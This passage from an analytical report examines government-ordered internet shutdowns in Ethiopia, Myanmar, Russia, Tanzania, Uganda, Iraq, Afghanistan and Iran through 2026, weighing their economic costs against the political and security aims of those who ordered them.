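That sum leaves out nearly all the harm to people in Tigray, who lost food, fuel and money at the same time. *Fighting in northern Ethiopia spurs fears of blackout and blockade* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera) reports that the war killed an estimated 600,000 people, and that the telecoms blackout and supply blockade together caused famine-like conditions for hundreds of thousands. The blockade of food and medicine probably caused most of this harm, but aid workers also delivered less because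 they couldn't phone clinics or pay drivers.

Some costs did reach the government. The European Union withheld budget support, and from January 2022 the United States ended Ethiopia's duty-free access to its market. Both were responding mainly to atrocities and the obstruction of humanitarian aid, so the government had little reason to think that restoring the internet alone would reverse either decision.

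Ethiopia's government restored service in Tigray after it had achieved most of its war aims. Under a peace agreement signed in Pretoria on 2 November 2022, the TPLF agreed to disarm and the government promised to reconnect the region. When Ethiopia hosted the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa later that month, its technology minister still had no date for restoring the internet in Tigray. Engineers had to repair long stretches of fibre, and many places remained offline into 2023.

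### Amhara from 2023

Fano, a loose group of militias from the Amhara region, fought on the government's side against the TPLF. It turned against Abiy in 2023 when he moved to dissolve the regions' own security forces. In early August Fano fighters entered several major towns. The government declared a state of emergency and cut off mobile data.

Amhara has more than 20 million people, over three times as many as Tigray, and borders the region around the capital. The economic loss was therefore larger, though the government again kept Addis Ababa online. Some Amhara cities regained mobile data in mid-2024 while the fighting continued. Officials did not explain why. They may have decided that the shutdown was doing little against fighters in the countryside, or that the cities were secure enough. At the end of 2024, both Amhara and Tigray still had much poorer connections than before their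 wars.

### Tigray cut off again

War returned to Tigray in September 2026. Seven armed groups, including the TPLF, announced an alliance to remove Abiy, and TPLF-led forces seized Mekelle's airport on 23 September. *Ethiopie : nouvelles perturbations de l'internet au Tigré* (Poireault, 2026) reports that new phone and internet disruptions began the next day. *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NetBlocks confirmed the disruption on 25 September, when its cause was still unclear.

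This time the rebels may have ordered the shutdown. Several sources told Reuters that the TPLF, which then governed Tigray, had told both operators to cut service. WardheerNews' *Tigray Cut Off Again as Communications Blackout Deepens Civilian Misery* (2026) reports that a source close to the party denied this and blamed the federal government. Ethio Telecom's service failed completely, while Safaricom's smaller network kept working in part. A photograph published with AFP's *Heavy fighting, telecoms disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026) shows people gathered at a phone shop in Mekelle on 25 September to buy and activate SIM cards.

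One source suggested that the shutdown was meant to reduce the federal army's advantage in drones. Military drones generally don't need the local phone network to fly, so a shutdown would more likely help by stopping informers from calling in targets.

If the TPLF did order the shutdown, it harmed its own supporters. Residents had been short of cash for months and depended on bank transfers and mobile money. An aid worker in Mekelle told the BBC that losing telecoms could be "devastating for everybody". In 2020, by contrast, the federal government had cut off people who mostly backed its enemy. In wartime, a ruling party that cuts off the people it depends on must think the military danger outweighs the harm to them.

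Kazziha and Kiyaro (2026) report in *Ethiopian official promises change in Tigray after troops retake regional capital* that the rebels withdrew from Mekelle on 3 October as government-allied fighters entered, and that flights to the city resumed on 11 October. Later that month, Access Now was still warning that renewed restrictions could deepen Tigray's isolation.

### Rakhine and Chin under an elected government

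Although Myanmar had several competing telecoms operators, the law let the communications ministry order any of them to suspend service in an emergency. Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo entered the market in 2014 and competed with a state operator. Mytel, part-owned by the army, followed in 2018.

On 21 June 2019 the ministry told all four mobile operators to switch off mobile data in eight townships of Rakhine State and one in neighbouring Chin State. The army was fighting the Arakan Army there, an ethnic Rakhine force that wants self-rule, and the ministry claimed that people were using the internet to coordinate illegal activities. The ministry was part of Aung San Suu Kyi's civilian government, whose party had won a landslide in 2015 and would win another in 2020. This long shutdown, like Kashmir's, therefore came from leaders who answered to voters, though few of those voters lived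 in the affected townships.

The government restored service in five townships in September 2019 and cut it again the following February. From August 2020 most of the area had only 2G service, which was too slow to load most websites. Human Rights Watch reported that some villagers had not heard of Covid-19 months into the pandemic.

On 3 February 2021, two days after seizing power, Myanmar's army restored full internet service to about a million people in the west of the country, in the same week that it began cutting off everyone else. It had fought the Arakan Army there until an informal ceasefire in late 2020, and probably wanted to keep the area quiet.

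### The coup of February 2021

Suu Kyi's party had won more than 80% of the elected seats in November 2020. The army alleged fraud, and on 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested her and took over the government.

The army tightened its control of the internet in stages.

| Date in 2021 | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Partial outage from about 3 a.m., mostly over by the afternoon |
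| 4–5 February | Platform blocks on Facebook and WhatsApp, then Twitter and Instagram |
| 6–7 February | National blackout lasting just over a day |
| 15 February to late April | Blackout every night from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. |
| 15 March | Mobile data off nationwide |
| 18 March | Public Wi-Fi off |
| 2 April | Wireless home broadband off |
| From late April | Mobile data gradually returns, at first only for services on an allowlist |

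The outage on the first day helped the army arrest politicians before they could warn each other. It also made banks across the country close for the day. The generals then took the narrower step of blocking Facebook, which was effectively the internet for many people in Myanmar. Many users moved to Twitter or installed VPNs. The army next cut all internet access over the weekend of 6 and 7 February, but tens of thousands of people marched. The army restored service on the Sunday afternoon, in time for the working week.

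The nightly blackouts covered a third of each day but few business hours, so a formula that counts every hour offline equally would overstate their cost to the economy. Police and soldiers made many of their arrests at night, when the blackouts kept neighbours from spreading a warning online.

By then the generals faced strikes by doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff as well as street protests, and on 22 February huge crowds joined a general strike. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to retire that July, and international courts were already examining the army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. If the coup failed, he and his colleagues could expect to lose their careers and perhaps their freedom. They therefore had reason to accept a very large national loss for even a modest improvement in the coup's chances of success.

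Myanmar's military rulers exempted the connections that business needed most. Fibre lines, which few households but many companies and banks had, kept working during the day through March and April. When mobile data began to return, the allowlist covered banking apps and, by late May, reportedly about 1,200 other services, including Netflix and Tinder. Facebook stayed blocked. Most cities regained full mobile access over the following months, except to the blocked platforms.

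By then, soldiers had killed hundreds of protesters and broken up the largest marches, and some of the opposition had left for the countryside to form armed groups. Fertig found that later shutdowns no longer had a significant effect on protests, which suggests that the army had less to gain by keeping the cities offline. The generals also needed electronic payments, because the bank strike had caused a severe cash shortage.

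The authorities then found cheaper ways to limit access. Mobile data prices roughly doubled in December 2021, and in January 2022 they raised taxes on data and added a charge for each new SIM card. These measures kept poorer users offline and raised revenue.

### What the generals gave up

Top10VPN estimated that internet shutdowns cost Myanmar $2.8 billion in 2021, roughly 4% of the country's GDP. The Star's *World's worst Internet clampdown cost Myanmar US$3bil in 2021* (2022) attributed the whole loss to the army's efforts to curb protests.

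Myanmar's wider economic losses were much larger than those from the internet shutdowns. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18% in the year to September 2021. It blamed the pandemic and the coup, which had closed factories, left banks short of staff and cash, and disrupted transport and the internet. In early 2022 it judged the economy to be about 30% smaller than it might have been without either.

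An 18% fall was worth roughly $14 billion, so even if the $2.8 billion figure is right, the shutdowns account for about a fifth of it. The true share is probably lower, because a shop whose suppliers were on strike and whose bank had no cash would have lost most of its sales even with working internet. The shutdowns were therefore a smaller decision for the generals than a $2.8 billion loss would have been, because they had already accepted most of the damage when they launched the coup and refused to reverse it.

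The army bore some of the loss itself. Its holding companies owned banks, factories and a stake in Mytel, and customers boycotted their products. But natural gas exports brought the state more than $1 billion a year in foreign currency. The gas flows to Thailand and China by pipeline, and its buyers do not need Myanmar's mobile network.

Later estimates fell, then rose again. Internet in Myanmar's *The Economic Cost of Internet Censorship in Myanmar* cites Top10VPN figures of $974 million for 2023 and $1.58 billion for 2024, and puts the 2024 figure at 2.4% of GDP. For 2025, Top10VPN estimates a loss of $1.89 billion, almost the same as Venezuela's and far below Russia's. That total leaves out some restrictions still in force. Top10VPN stopped counting Myanmar's block on X in February 2025, a year after the authorities renewed it.

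Myanmar's generals kept imposing shutdowns from 2023 to 2025, despite estimated losses of just under $1 billion to almost $1.9 billion a year. Those losses are for the whole country, and the army's own share is not specified.

### Telenor's exit

Telenor had about 18 million customers in Myanmar, a third of the population. In the first two weeks after the coup, it published the shutdown orders it received. On 14 February 2021, it announced that it could no longer publish them. It kept carrying out the orders and said it had to consider its employees' safety.

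In May 2021 the company wrote off the entire value of its Myanmar business, about $780 million. Two months later it agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. It later said the authorities had been pressing it to activate equipment for intercepting calls and messages, and that it believed doing so would break European sanctions and go against its own principles. The shutdowns helped make the market unworkable, but the pressure to enable surveillance seems to have been the deciding factor in the sale.

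The authorities approved the sale only after a local conglomerate, Shwe Byain Phyu, joined as majority owner. Activists said the conglomerate had ties to the army and that the deal would give it years of customers' call records. The sale closed in March 2022. Ooredoo agreed to sell its Myanmar business that September.

Shutdown cost formulas miss this kind of long-term damage to a country. Two of the largest foreign investors left, and others saw how much Telenor had lost. But the exit also had advantages for the generals. Telenor's shareholders, the largest of which is the Norwegian state, took the loss, and the new owners were less likely to publish orders or object to wiretaps. Telenor's departure may therefore have made the next shutdown easier by removing an obstacle, even though economists usually list the flight of foreign investors among the costs that should restrain a government.

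### Myanmar since the war spread

As armed resistance grew, the army went back to regional shutdowns. From the autumn of 2021 it cut mobile data in townships across Sagaing, Magway and Chin, often around military operations. Access Now counted 85 shutdowns in Myanmar in 2024 and 95 in 2025, the most of any country in both years. Top10VPN lists one shutdown that lasted all of 2025.

Myanmar's army is not alone in cutting connections in the country. Access Now's *internet shutdowns 2024* records shutdowns that Thailand and China imposed inside Myanmar. Both countries have been trying to close online scam compounds near their borders. Burma News International's *Digital Repression Persists Across Junta and Resistance-Controlled Areas in Myanmar, Report Finds* describes telecoms restrictions between May and July 2026 in areas held by the army, revolutionary forces and ethnic armed organisations.

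Where the army still controls the network, it has become better at filtering. It began blocking VPNs on 31 May 2024, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *The Great Firewall of Myanmar*. Freedom House's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025) says that the block relied on newly installed equipment for inspecting traffic. It gives the country 9 points out of 100 for internet freedom, the same as China. Banks can still operate in a city with filtered internet, so the army can control what people read there at a lower cost than a blackout. It continues to cut the connection altogether in contested countryside, where it has less tax revenue to lose and more reason to disrupt phone calls between fighters.

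### Deliberate cuts and war damage

War also disables networks without anyone ordering a shutdown. Shells hit towers, generators run out of fuel and thieves take batteries. The Internet Society finds that deliberate disruptions are becoming harder to tell apart from infrastructure failures. Rulers and their opponents also attack equipment deliberately. Myanmar's resistance groups blew up hundreds of Mytel's towers in 2021 because the army part-owned the company.

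Timing is the best clue to whether an outage was ordered or caused by damage. When several operators lose service across a wide area in the same minute and recover together, someone almost certainly ordered the shutdown. Myanmar's nightly blackouts are the clearest example. Damage usually spreads unevenly, affects one operator more than another, and follows power cuts or fighting. This test doesn't settle why Safaricom's network partly survived in Tigray in September 2026. Safaricom may have only partly obeyed an order, or its equipment may have escaped damage or a power failure that disabled Ethio Telecom's.

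Responsibility for an outage is hardest to assign when fighting damages the network and someone then chooses to block repairs. Suppose a shell cuts a region's main cable. Engineers could repair it in a week, but the army refuses them permission to travel for a year. The army is responsible for all but a week of the outage, yet monitors abroad would see the same absence of traffic throughout. To divide responsibility, they would need to know when repair crews asked for access and who refused it, and such records rarely come out during a war.

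Tigray probably had all three kinds of outage at different times. The sudden loss of service in November 2020 looks deliberate, whoever was responsible. Fighting then damaged cables and towers. After the peace agreement, service was slow to return because repairs were needed and the government was in no hurry to restore it.

### Shutdowns with no end date

In *Deliberately forgotten* (20 October 2026), Rosson and Anthonio report that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year and accuse those responsible of trying to keep entire populations permanently disconnected. Access Now gathered anonymous testimony between 2024 and 2026 from places including Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and Annobón, an island in Equatorial Guinea that has been largely offline since July 2024. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions* summarises one of the main arguments, that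 people often still can't get online after officials announce the end of a shutdown.

The testimony is good evidence of what it is like to live through such a shutdown, but not of how common the experience is. It probably understates the worst cases, because people with no connection are the hardest to interview. The claim that rulers want permanent disconnection fits Annobón, where there is no war and residents lost service after complaining about a construction company's use of explosives. But in Tigray, the government eventually reconnected people once it had a peace agreement. A ruler may also leave a region offline for years simply because nobody with influence is asking to restore service.

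This neglect can get worse over time. At the start of a shutdown, reconnecting a region costs almost nothing, because engineers only have to turn the network back on. After two years of war, the region may need new towers, cables and generators. If repairs would cost $50 million and the region brings in $5 million a year in taxes, the government would need ten years to recover the money. It would then save money by leaving the region offline, even if it no longer feared how people there might use the internet.

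## Russia, elections and exams: shutdowns ordered as a precaution

The rulers of Ethiopia and Myanmar cut the internet while fighting armed opponents at home. Russia's government faces no rebellion, yet its shutdowns cost more in 2025 than those of all other countries combined, by Top10VPN's estimate. Other governments have shut down the internet nationwide for a school exam, or days before an election.

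### Russia's platform blocks

Within three weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia's government blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. According to the data publisher Statista, the government wanted to limit what Russians learned about the invasion and to retaliate against platforms that had banned Russian state media.

Top10VPN's estimate of the cost was $861 million in mid-March (Daniel 2022, *Russia’s social media shutdown is expensive*) and $1.21 billion by 22 March, an increase of about $70 million a day. Top10VPN counted losses at about this rate for the rest of 2022, although many Russians moved to Telegram and the Russian network VK. State-linked companies control VK, so the government's allies gained some of the users that Facebook and Instagram lost.

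In early 2026 the government blocked WhatsApp and began slowing Telegram, which had more than 95 million users. Officials urged people to switch to Max, a state-backed messaging app preinstalled on every phone sold in Russia. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) notes that pro-government channels lost more of their audience to the Telegram restrictions than opposition outlets, whose readers already knew how to get around blocks.

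### Mobile internet cuts

Russia's cuts to mobile data began around the Victory Day parade on 9 May 2025. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025), Sarkis Darbinyan, a lawyer and co-founder of the anti-censorship group Roskomsvoboda, describes a four-day shutdown in Moscow and St Petersburg. On 1 June, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks parked nearby. Pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile networks. After the attack, cuts spread as far as Buryatia, a Siberian republic about 4,500 kilometres from Ukraine.

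Na Svyazi, a monitoring project that relies largely on user reports, has recorded around 2,000 internet cuts a month since mid-2025, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026). In March 2026 it recorded cuts in an average of 63 regions a day, out of the 89 that Russia claims.

During a cut, people can often still open services on an official allowlist. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the list had more than 900 entries, including the technology company Yandex, the online marketplace Ozon and the government services portal. Officials choose from popular Russian sites and from proposals by ministries and regional governments, and the security agencies must agree. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said the list was close to operators' technical limit. A listed marketplace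 can keep selling during a cut and may pick up customers from unlisted small shops.

Even when mobile data is on, Russian networks let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of data from many Western sites, including those that use Cloudflare, an American company whose network delivers a large share of the web. That is enough for a few pages of plain text but not for a typical photograph, so a site starts to load and then stalls.

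### Checking the $11.9 billion estimate

Top10VPN estimates that internet restrictions cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, or about 0.5% of GDP. Nearly a third of this is a rough figure for the 16-kilobyte throttling. The remaining $8.2 billion covers the mobile cuts and other restrictions. Most of these came after 9 May, so their estimated cost averages about $35 million a day for the rest of the year.

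Losses in Moscow offer a rough check on Top10VPN's figure of $35 million a day for the whole country. When the authorities cut mobile internet in central Moscow in March 2026, businesses there lost about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day by an early estimate, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), an analysis from a Polish state research centre. Moscow produces roughly a fifth of Russia's output, so cuts with the same effect everywhere would cost about $60 million a day. For Top10VPN's figure to be right, more than half of the Russian economy would have to be disrupted as badly as Moscow was that March, on an average day. That share looks too high, because many regional cuts came at night or lasted only hours. But OSW thinks the true cost in Moscow may have been several times the early estimate, which would make Top10VPN's figure quite possible.

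Russians have also changed their habits, which a formula based on GDP doesn't measure. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic fell in the first half of 2026, by 40% in some regions. State bodies bought three times as many landline phones in the first eight months of the year, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026). These changes make the next shutdown less disruptive, but the phones cost money and the lost mobile business may not return.

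### Nineteen days in Moscow

For most of the first year, the cuts mainly affected the regions. Then in March 2026 central Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, ordered the shutdown and gave operators a map of the cell towers to switch off, according to the news outlet The Bell, cited in Prokopenko's *Russia's Elite Conflict Over Internet Restrictions Does Not Herald Regime Collapse* (2026). Muscovites began carrying cash and saving screenshots of directions before leaving home, according to The Moscow Times' *In Moscow a week of mobile internet shutdowns* (2026).

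Small firms suffered most because they depend on phones to reach customers. The Star's *Russia's internet crackdown hobbles small businesses* (2026) reports that about 2.9 million small and medium-sized firms and 14.1 million self-employed Russians use messaging apps for work.

In late March Alexander Shokhin, who heads Russia's main association of large businesses, complained about the restrictions in front of President Vladimir Putin. The Public's *Putin has effectively confirmed further internet blackouts in Russia* says Putin did not react, but later cited Ukrainian drones in a private meeting with business leaders. Bankers and business-minded officials also lobbied him. Others were frustrated but afraid to tell him, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian officials and business leaders reportedly frustrated with internet restrictions* (2026). Its sources said Putin has a limited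 grasp of technology and relies on what security officials tell him. If so, he may not have had a clear idea of what the cuts were costing.

Prokopenko, a fellow at the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, thinks the objections that mattered came from inside the presidential administration. The officials who manage elections needed the internet and Telegram to prepare for the parliamentary vote in September. State-linked pollsters publish Putin's ratings only with these officials' approval, and one such pollster reported a ten-point fall between March and April. Prokopenko interprets the release of that result as a message to Putin that the FSB had gone too far.

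Putin first spoke publicly about the cuts on 23 April, when he defended them as protection against terrorism. He rejected calls for advance notice, saying criminals would adjust their plans (The Moscow Times' *Putin Defends Mobile Internet Outages as Necessary Measure in Fight Against Terrorism* (2026)). He also told the government and the FSB to make sure by 1 July that payment systems and public services would keep working during restrictions. In May the Kremlin said it would not compensate businesses for the Moscow shutdown.

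The FSB kept its power to order cuts. The complaints led to protection for the services that officials and large companies most needed, so the people who decide on cuts lose less from them and can order the next one more easily. The cuts have continued at about the same rate, affecting 60–70 regions every day in November 2026.

Meduza's *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29* (2026) reports that in October the digital ministry announced three days of mobile internet restrictions in central Moscow during two international summits. The ministry gave the dates, starting times and area in advance, although Putin had argued in April that notice helps criminals. By then, Russians often couldn't tell a shutdown from a fault. When mobile and home internet failed in parts of Moscow and St Petersburg on the morning of 23 November, the cause was unknown, according to Meduza's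 *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026).

### Drones or political control

Cutting mobile data would hinder an attack like Operation Spiderweb, because a distant pilot needs a live connection to steer the drone. Ukraine's security service valued the damage from that attack at $7 billion, though American officials thought the service had hit far fewer aircraft than it claimed. The mobile cuts may have been worth their cost to the whole country if they prevented even one or two attacks of that size, but nobody outside the security services can tell whether they did.

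A journalistic investigation cited by Russian Election Monitor found that only about 40% of initial cuts coincided with drone attacks. This is weaker evidence against the official explanation than it seems, since any precaution produces false alarms. If drones rarely attacked on days when the internet stayed on, a 40% match would suggest that officials were responding to real warnings.

The official explanation is harder to apply to Buryatia, which has not declared a single drone alert or closed its airports during the war, according to The Moscow Times' *Глава Бурятии заявил, что блокировки интернета не отменят до конца войны* (2026). The republic's head, Alexei Tsydenov, nevertheless said in November 2026 that the restrictions would last until the war ended. He pointed to the 2025 strike on an airbase in neighbouring Irkutsk region, and Buryatia has factories that make drones for the front.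 He had also said in May that people used to live normally without the internet, so he may not have thought the cuts cost very much.

Several research groups outside Russia give more weight to political control. OSW considers the security argument largely a pretext for cutting Russians off from independent information. Chatham House sees the shutdowns as an early test of a Russian version of China's censorship system. The American think tank ISW argues that Putin expects to demand further unpopular sacrifices for the war and wants to stop people from expressing their anger.

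Their argument is strongest for the restrictions that have little to do with drones, such as blocking WhatsApp and slowing foreign websites on home connections. Officials say that Ukraine recruits saboteurs through messaging apps, which may explain some of the pressure on Telegram, but the push towards an app the FSB can probably monitor looks more like surveillance. Mobile cuts are a poor form of censorship, because people can read the same news over Wi-Fi at home. Fear of drones probably explains why the mobile cuts began and much of why they continue, while political control better explains the platform blocks and the throttling, and the FSB benefits from both drone defence and political control.

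The public reaction has given the Kremlin little reason to stop the shutdowns. In a March 2026 survey by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 77% of respondents reported trouble with mobile internet in the previous month. Putin's approval rating was 86% in May 2025 and 85% in December. It fell to 79% in the spring of 2026, but Prokopenko attributes the decline mainly to the economy and weariness with the war.

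### Elections in Tanzania and Uganda

Governments can plan shutdowns around elections because they know when protests are most likely. They can also expect the cost to be limited, since the risk of protests usually fades within days of the result.

Tanzania's President Samia Suluhu Hassan faced no serious rival in the election of 29 October 2025. One leading opponent was on trial for treason, and officials had disqualified another. Young people protested in several cities on election day. The government cut the internet within hours and, apart from one brief return, kept it off for about five days. Belson's *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* lists the cut among the government-ordered shutdowns of that quarter. Hassan's government already controlled the result, so the protests threatened it more than the vote did. Security forces killed hundreds of people while the country was offline, and the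 blackout delayed pictures of the killings.

Uganda's government cut the internet on 13 January 2026, two days before the election. On 5 January it had denied planning to do so, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). Officials said they wanted to prevent misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. President Yoweri Museveni's main opponent was Bobi Wine, a singer with a large following among young people. Protests over Wine's arrest during the previous campaign, in November 2020, had ended with more than 50 deaths. The blackout made it harder for the opposition to collect results from polling stations and publish its own count.

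Uganda's internet service returned after 101 hours, once officials had declared Museveni the winner of the election. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports that the blackout cost $16 million, by Top10VPN's estimate, and that social media blocks left in place afterwards cost a further $8.6 million.

Museveni might have ordered the blackout even if his own circle had to pay its whole cost. If they valued power at $1 billion, they would have gained from the blackout as long as they expected it to lower their chance of losing power by more than 1.6 percentage points. With so much at stake, a ruler can order a short shutdown as a precaution without expecting an uprising.

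### Why governments cut a whole country for an exam

Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) counts 19 government-directed shutdowns in that quarter, 18 of them for exams in Iraq. The count evidently leaves out most of Russia's local mobile cuts, of which Na Svyazi records thousands. It also treats each exam-day cut as a separate shutdown. Still, it shows how routine exam shutdowns have become in Iraq, where governments have imposed them for about a decade.

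Iraqi pupils across the country sit the same exam at the same time, and the results decide who gets into which university. If someone photographs a paper on its way to one school, pupils everywhere can receive it through a messaging app before the exam starts. Officials can't find that photograph among millions of encrypted messages, and if they block one app, the sellers of leaked papers move to another. Cutting the whole network for a couple of hours in the early morning stops all the apps at once and needs no special equipment.

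Syria has used the same method for years. TechRadar's *Disasters, shutdowns, and cable damage galore* reports that Syrian officials said the cuts had helped them combat organised cheating, but they were judging their own policy. A cut also doesn't stop pupils from using an exam paper that leaked the night before or notes on paper.

Top10VPN estimates that exam shutdowns cost more than $140 million worldwide in 2025. That is less than 1% of its total for all shutdowns, even though exam shutdowns were almost as frequent as those meant to control information. After several years, the shutdown is a routine part of the exam timetable. An official who cancelled it could be blamed if a paper leaked, while the benefits would go to shopkeepers and hospital patients, who are other ministers' responsibility.

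Schools can prevent cheating without a shutdown by searching pupils for phones, jamming signals in the exam hall or using several versions of a paper. Jordan's messaging blocks in 2025 affected only a few cell towers near exam centres, and their economic effect was too small for Top10VPN to include. Algeria, which had previously cut the internet nationwide, apparently ordered no exam cuts that year. Top10VPN says this contributed to a 65% fall in the worldwide impact of exam shutdowns, which implies they cost about $400 million in 2024.

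These changes fit the idea that governments respond to cost when the threat is minor and a cheaper precaution is available, but Iraq's leaders have had the same alternatives all along. IT Brief UK reports that Sudan also had ten exam-related internet shutdowns in April 2026, during a civil war.

### Afghanistan's two-day blackout

Afghanistan is the clearest recent case of a government retreating from a national blackout. In September 2025 the Taliban, who have ruled the country since 2021, banned fibre-optic internet in several provinces. Local officials said the movement's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had ordered the ban to prevent immorality. On 29 September almost the whole country went offline. Mobile phones failed too, because calls travelled over the same fibre network.

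The blackout disrupted the government as much as the public. Ministries in Kabul couldn't reach their provincial offices, banks closed, airlines cancelled flights and customs posts struggled to clear goods. Aid agencies lost contact with their staff weeks after an earthquake in the east had killed more than 2,000 people. Akhundzada governs from Kandahar, in the south, through written decrees and a small circle of clerics, and he depended on these services much less than his ministers did.

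Service returned on 1 October, after about 48 hours. Taliban officials denied there had been a ban and blamed worn-out cables, though a nationwide fault that ended so suddenly would be very unusual. According to later press reports, ministers in Kabul persuaded the prime minister to restore the connection against Akhundzada's wishes. Outsiders know little about how the Taliban leadership makes decisions, and the ministers may also have seen a chance to limit Akhundzada's power.

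No revolt was under way, so the shutdown did little to protect the Taliban's rule. It was also very costly, because they had neither an allowlist nor a national intranet to keep their own offices running. About a week after the internet returned, users reported that filters were blocking some content on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. This filtering left banks and airports online.

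## Iran from 2019 to the 2026 blackout

Unlike the Taliban, Iran's government had spent more than a decade building a national intranet. It imposed five major shutdowns between November 2019 and May 2026, and the last two kept most Iranians off the global internet for more than 100 days.

| Shutdown | Threat | Length | What stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | About 6 days | Much of the domestic network |
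| September 2022 | Protests over Mahsa Amini's death | About 100 hours of nightly cuts over two weeks | Fixed lines, and mobile data by day |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | One to two weeks | Domestic services and about a tenth of foreign traffic |
| January 2026 | Protests in every province | 17–20 days | At first, almost nothing |
| February–May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | 86–88 days | The domestic network, and foreign access for selected users |

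The main decision-maker on shutdowns is the Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs and which includes military commanders and senior ministers. Its decisions take effect only when the supreme leader approves them. The council ordered the 2019 shutdown and the wartime blackout of 2026. Officials said less about who ordered the others, though security agencies were clearly involved. The communications ministry carries out such orders through the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, the state firm that runs the main international gateway.

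### A domestic network to lower the cost

Iran's national intranet, the National Information Network, connects the country's data centres, banks, government offices and internet providers so that traffic between them can stay inside the country. When someone in Tehran orders a taxi through an Iranian app, the phone looks up the app's address on a domestic server and connects to a computer in an Iranian data centre. The passenger pays through the domestic card network. Engineers can block all traffic at the international gateway without interrupting any of these steps.

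Officials present the network as a project for cybersecurity and digital sovereignty. It also offers a way around the dictator's dilemma, since taxis, banks and schools can stay online during a blackout.

The saving applies only to business that runs entirely inside Iran. Suppose a clothes shop gets 100 orders a day, 80 from people who find it on Instagram and 20 through its own website, which an Iranian company hosts. During a blackout, the website, the courier's app and the customer's bank card can still work, but the shop loses the 80 orders from Instagram.

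The network's first big test came in November 2019. On the 15th the government raised the price of petrol by at least 50%, and protests broke out in about 100 cities and towns. Iran's Security Council ordered a shutdown the next day. Reuters later reported that security forces had killed about 1,500 people, a figure the government denied. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths.

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes the 2019 shutdown as a near-total blackout of mobile and fixed lines, in which some access to the domestic network survived. Providers used different methods, with some withdrawing their routes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iran's address blocks announced to the rest of the world fell from 85.1% to 54.7%.

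### Night curfews and a hidden blackout

Mahsa Amini, 22, died in September 2022 after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. The protests that followed lasted for months. This time the authorities cut mobile data in the evenings and at night, when most protests took place, and left fixed lines on. Aceto and colleagues attribute this choice to the economic cost and political consequences of a full blackout. The government also blocked Instagram and WhatsApp, which many small businesses used to find customers.

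Like Myanmar's nightly blackouts, the curfews spared most of the working day, which is good evidence that economic cost can influence how a government designs a shutdown. The protests were large but did not bring the government close to collapse, so it could risk trying the narrower measure.

The next shutdown followed Israel's bombing of Iran, which began on 13 June 2025. Within days, hackers had disrupted one of the country's largest banks and destroyed about $90 million held at a cryptocurrency exchange. The government said it was restricting the internet to prevent more cyberattacks. Engineers left the routes in place but filtered traffic at the gateway, returning false addresses for foreign sites and allowing only approved types of connection. International traffic fell by about 90%, though according to Aceto and colleagues, millions of people kept some foreign access through circumvention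 tools.

### January 2026

Protests over a collapsing currency began in late December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran's bazaar closed their shops. ACLED (2026) reports that they spread to all 31 provinces. Many protesters called for the end of the Islamic Republic, and US President Donald Trump threatened military action if the authorities killed more of them. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the government would "not back down", and the Security Council promised "no leniency" towards "saboteurs", according to the American think tank CFR.

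For the first eleven days of the protests, the authorities restricted internet access in the places where people were protesting. Some districts lost service while others nearby kept it. In some places, phones showed a connection but most apps would not load. On the evening of 8 January, engineers cut almost all of the country's international traffic in a little over two hours.

The domestic network went down too. Aceto and colleagues report that in the first phase the authorities cut landlines and the privileged SIM cards that give officials and other favoured users unfiltered access. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, cited estimates that 95–99% of the country's communications were blocked. Amin Sabeti, a cybersecurity expert, told Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, that the blackout had disrupted domestic services that had kept working during earlier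 crackdowns. Khamenei's office kept posting on X, so a few connections remained.

The National Information Network was supposed to make disconnection affordable, but the government gave up much of that benefit on the night it felt most threatened, probably because protesters could use the network too. They could share a meeting point through Iranian messaging apps and spread news of a shooting by landline. A domestic network therefore lowers the cost of a shutdown only if the government fears its citizens' contact with the outside world more than their contact with each other.

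Rights groups say security forces killed thousands of people during the crackdown. For days or weeks, the blackout kept most pictures of the killings from leaving the country. It may also have helped stop the protests, but its separate effect is unclear because the shootings and mass arrests happened at the same time.

The authorities also tried to block satellite internet. They jammed the GPS signals that Starlink terminals use to find their position, causing users to lose about 30% of their data on average and up to 80% in some areas. Security forces searched homes and confiscated dishes. Officials claimed to have cut off 40,000 Starlink connections. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) cites estimates that about half a million people had access to Starlink, mostly in northern Tehran.

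Foreign traffic briefly returned on 18 January and came back more steadily from the 25th. Most people could reach only sites on an approved list. In mid-February traffic was still at about half its earlier level.

### The wartime blackout

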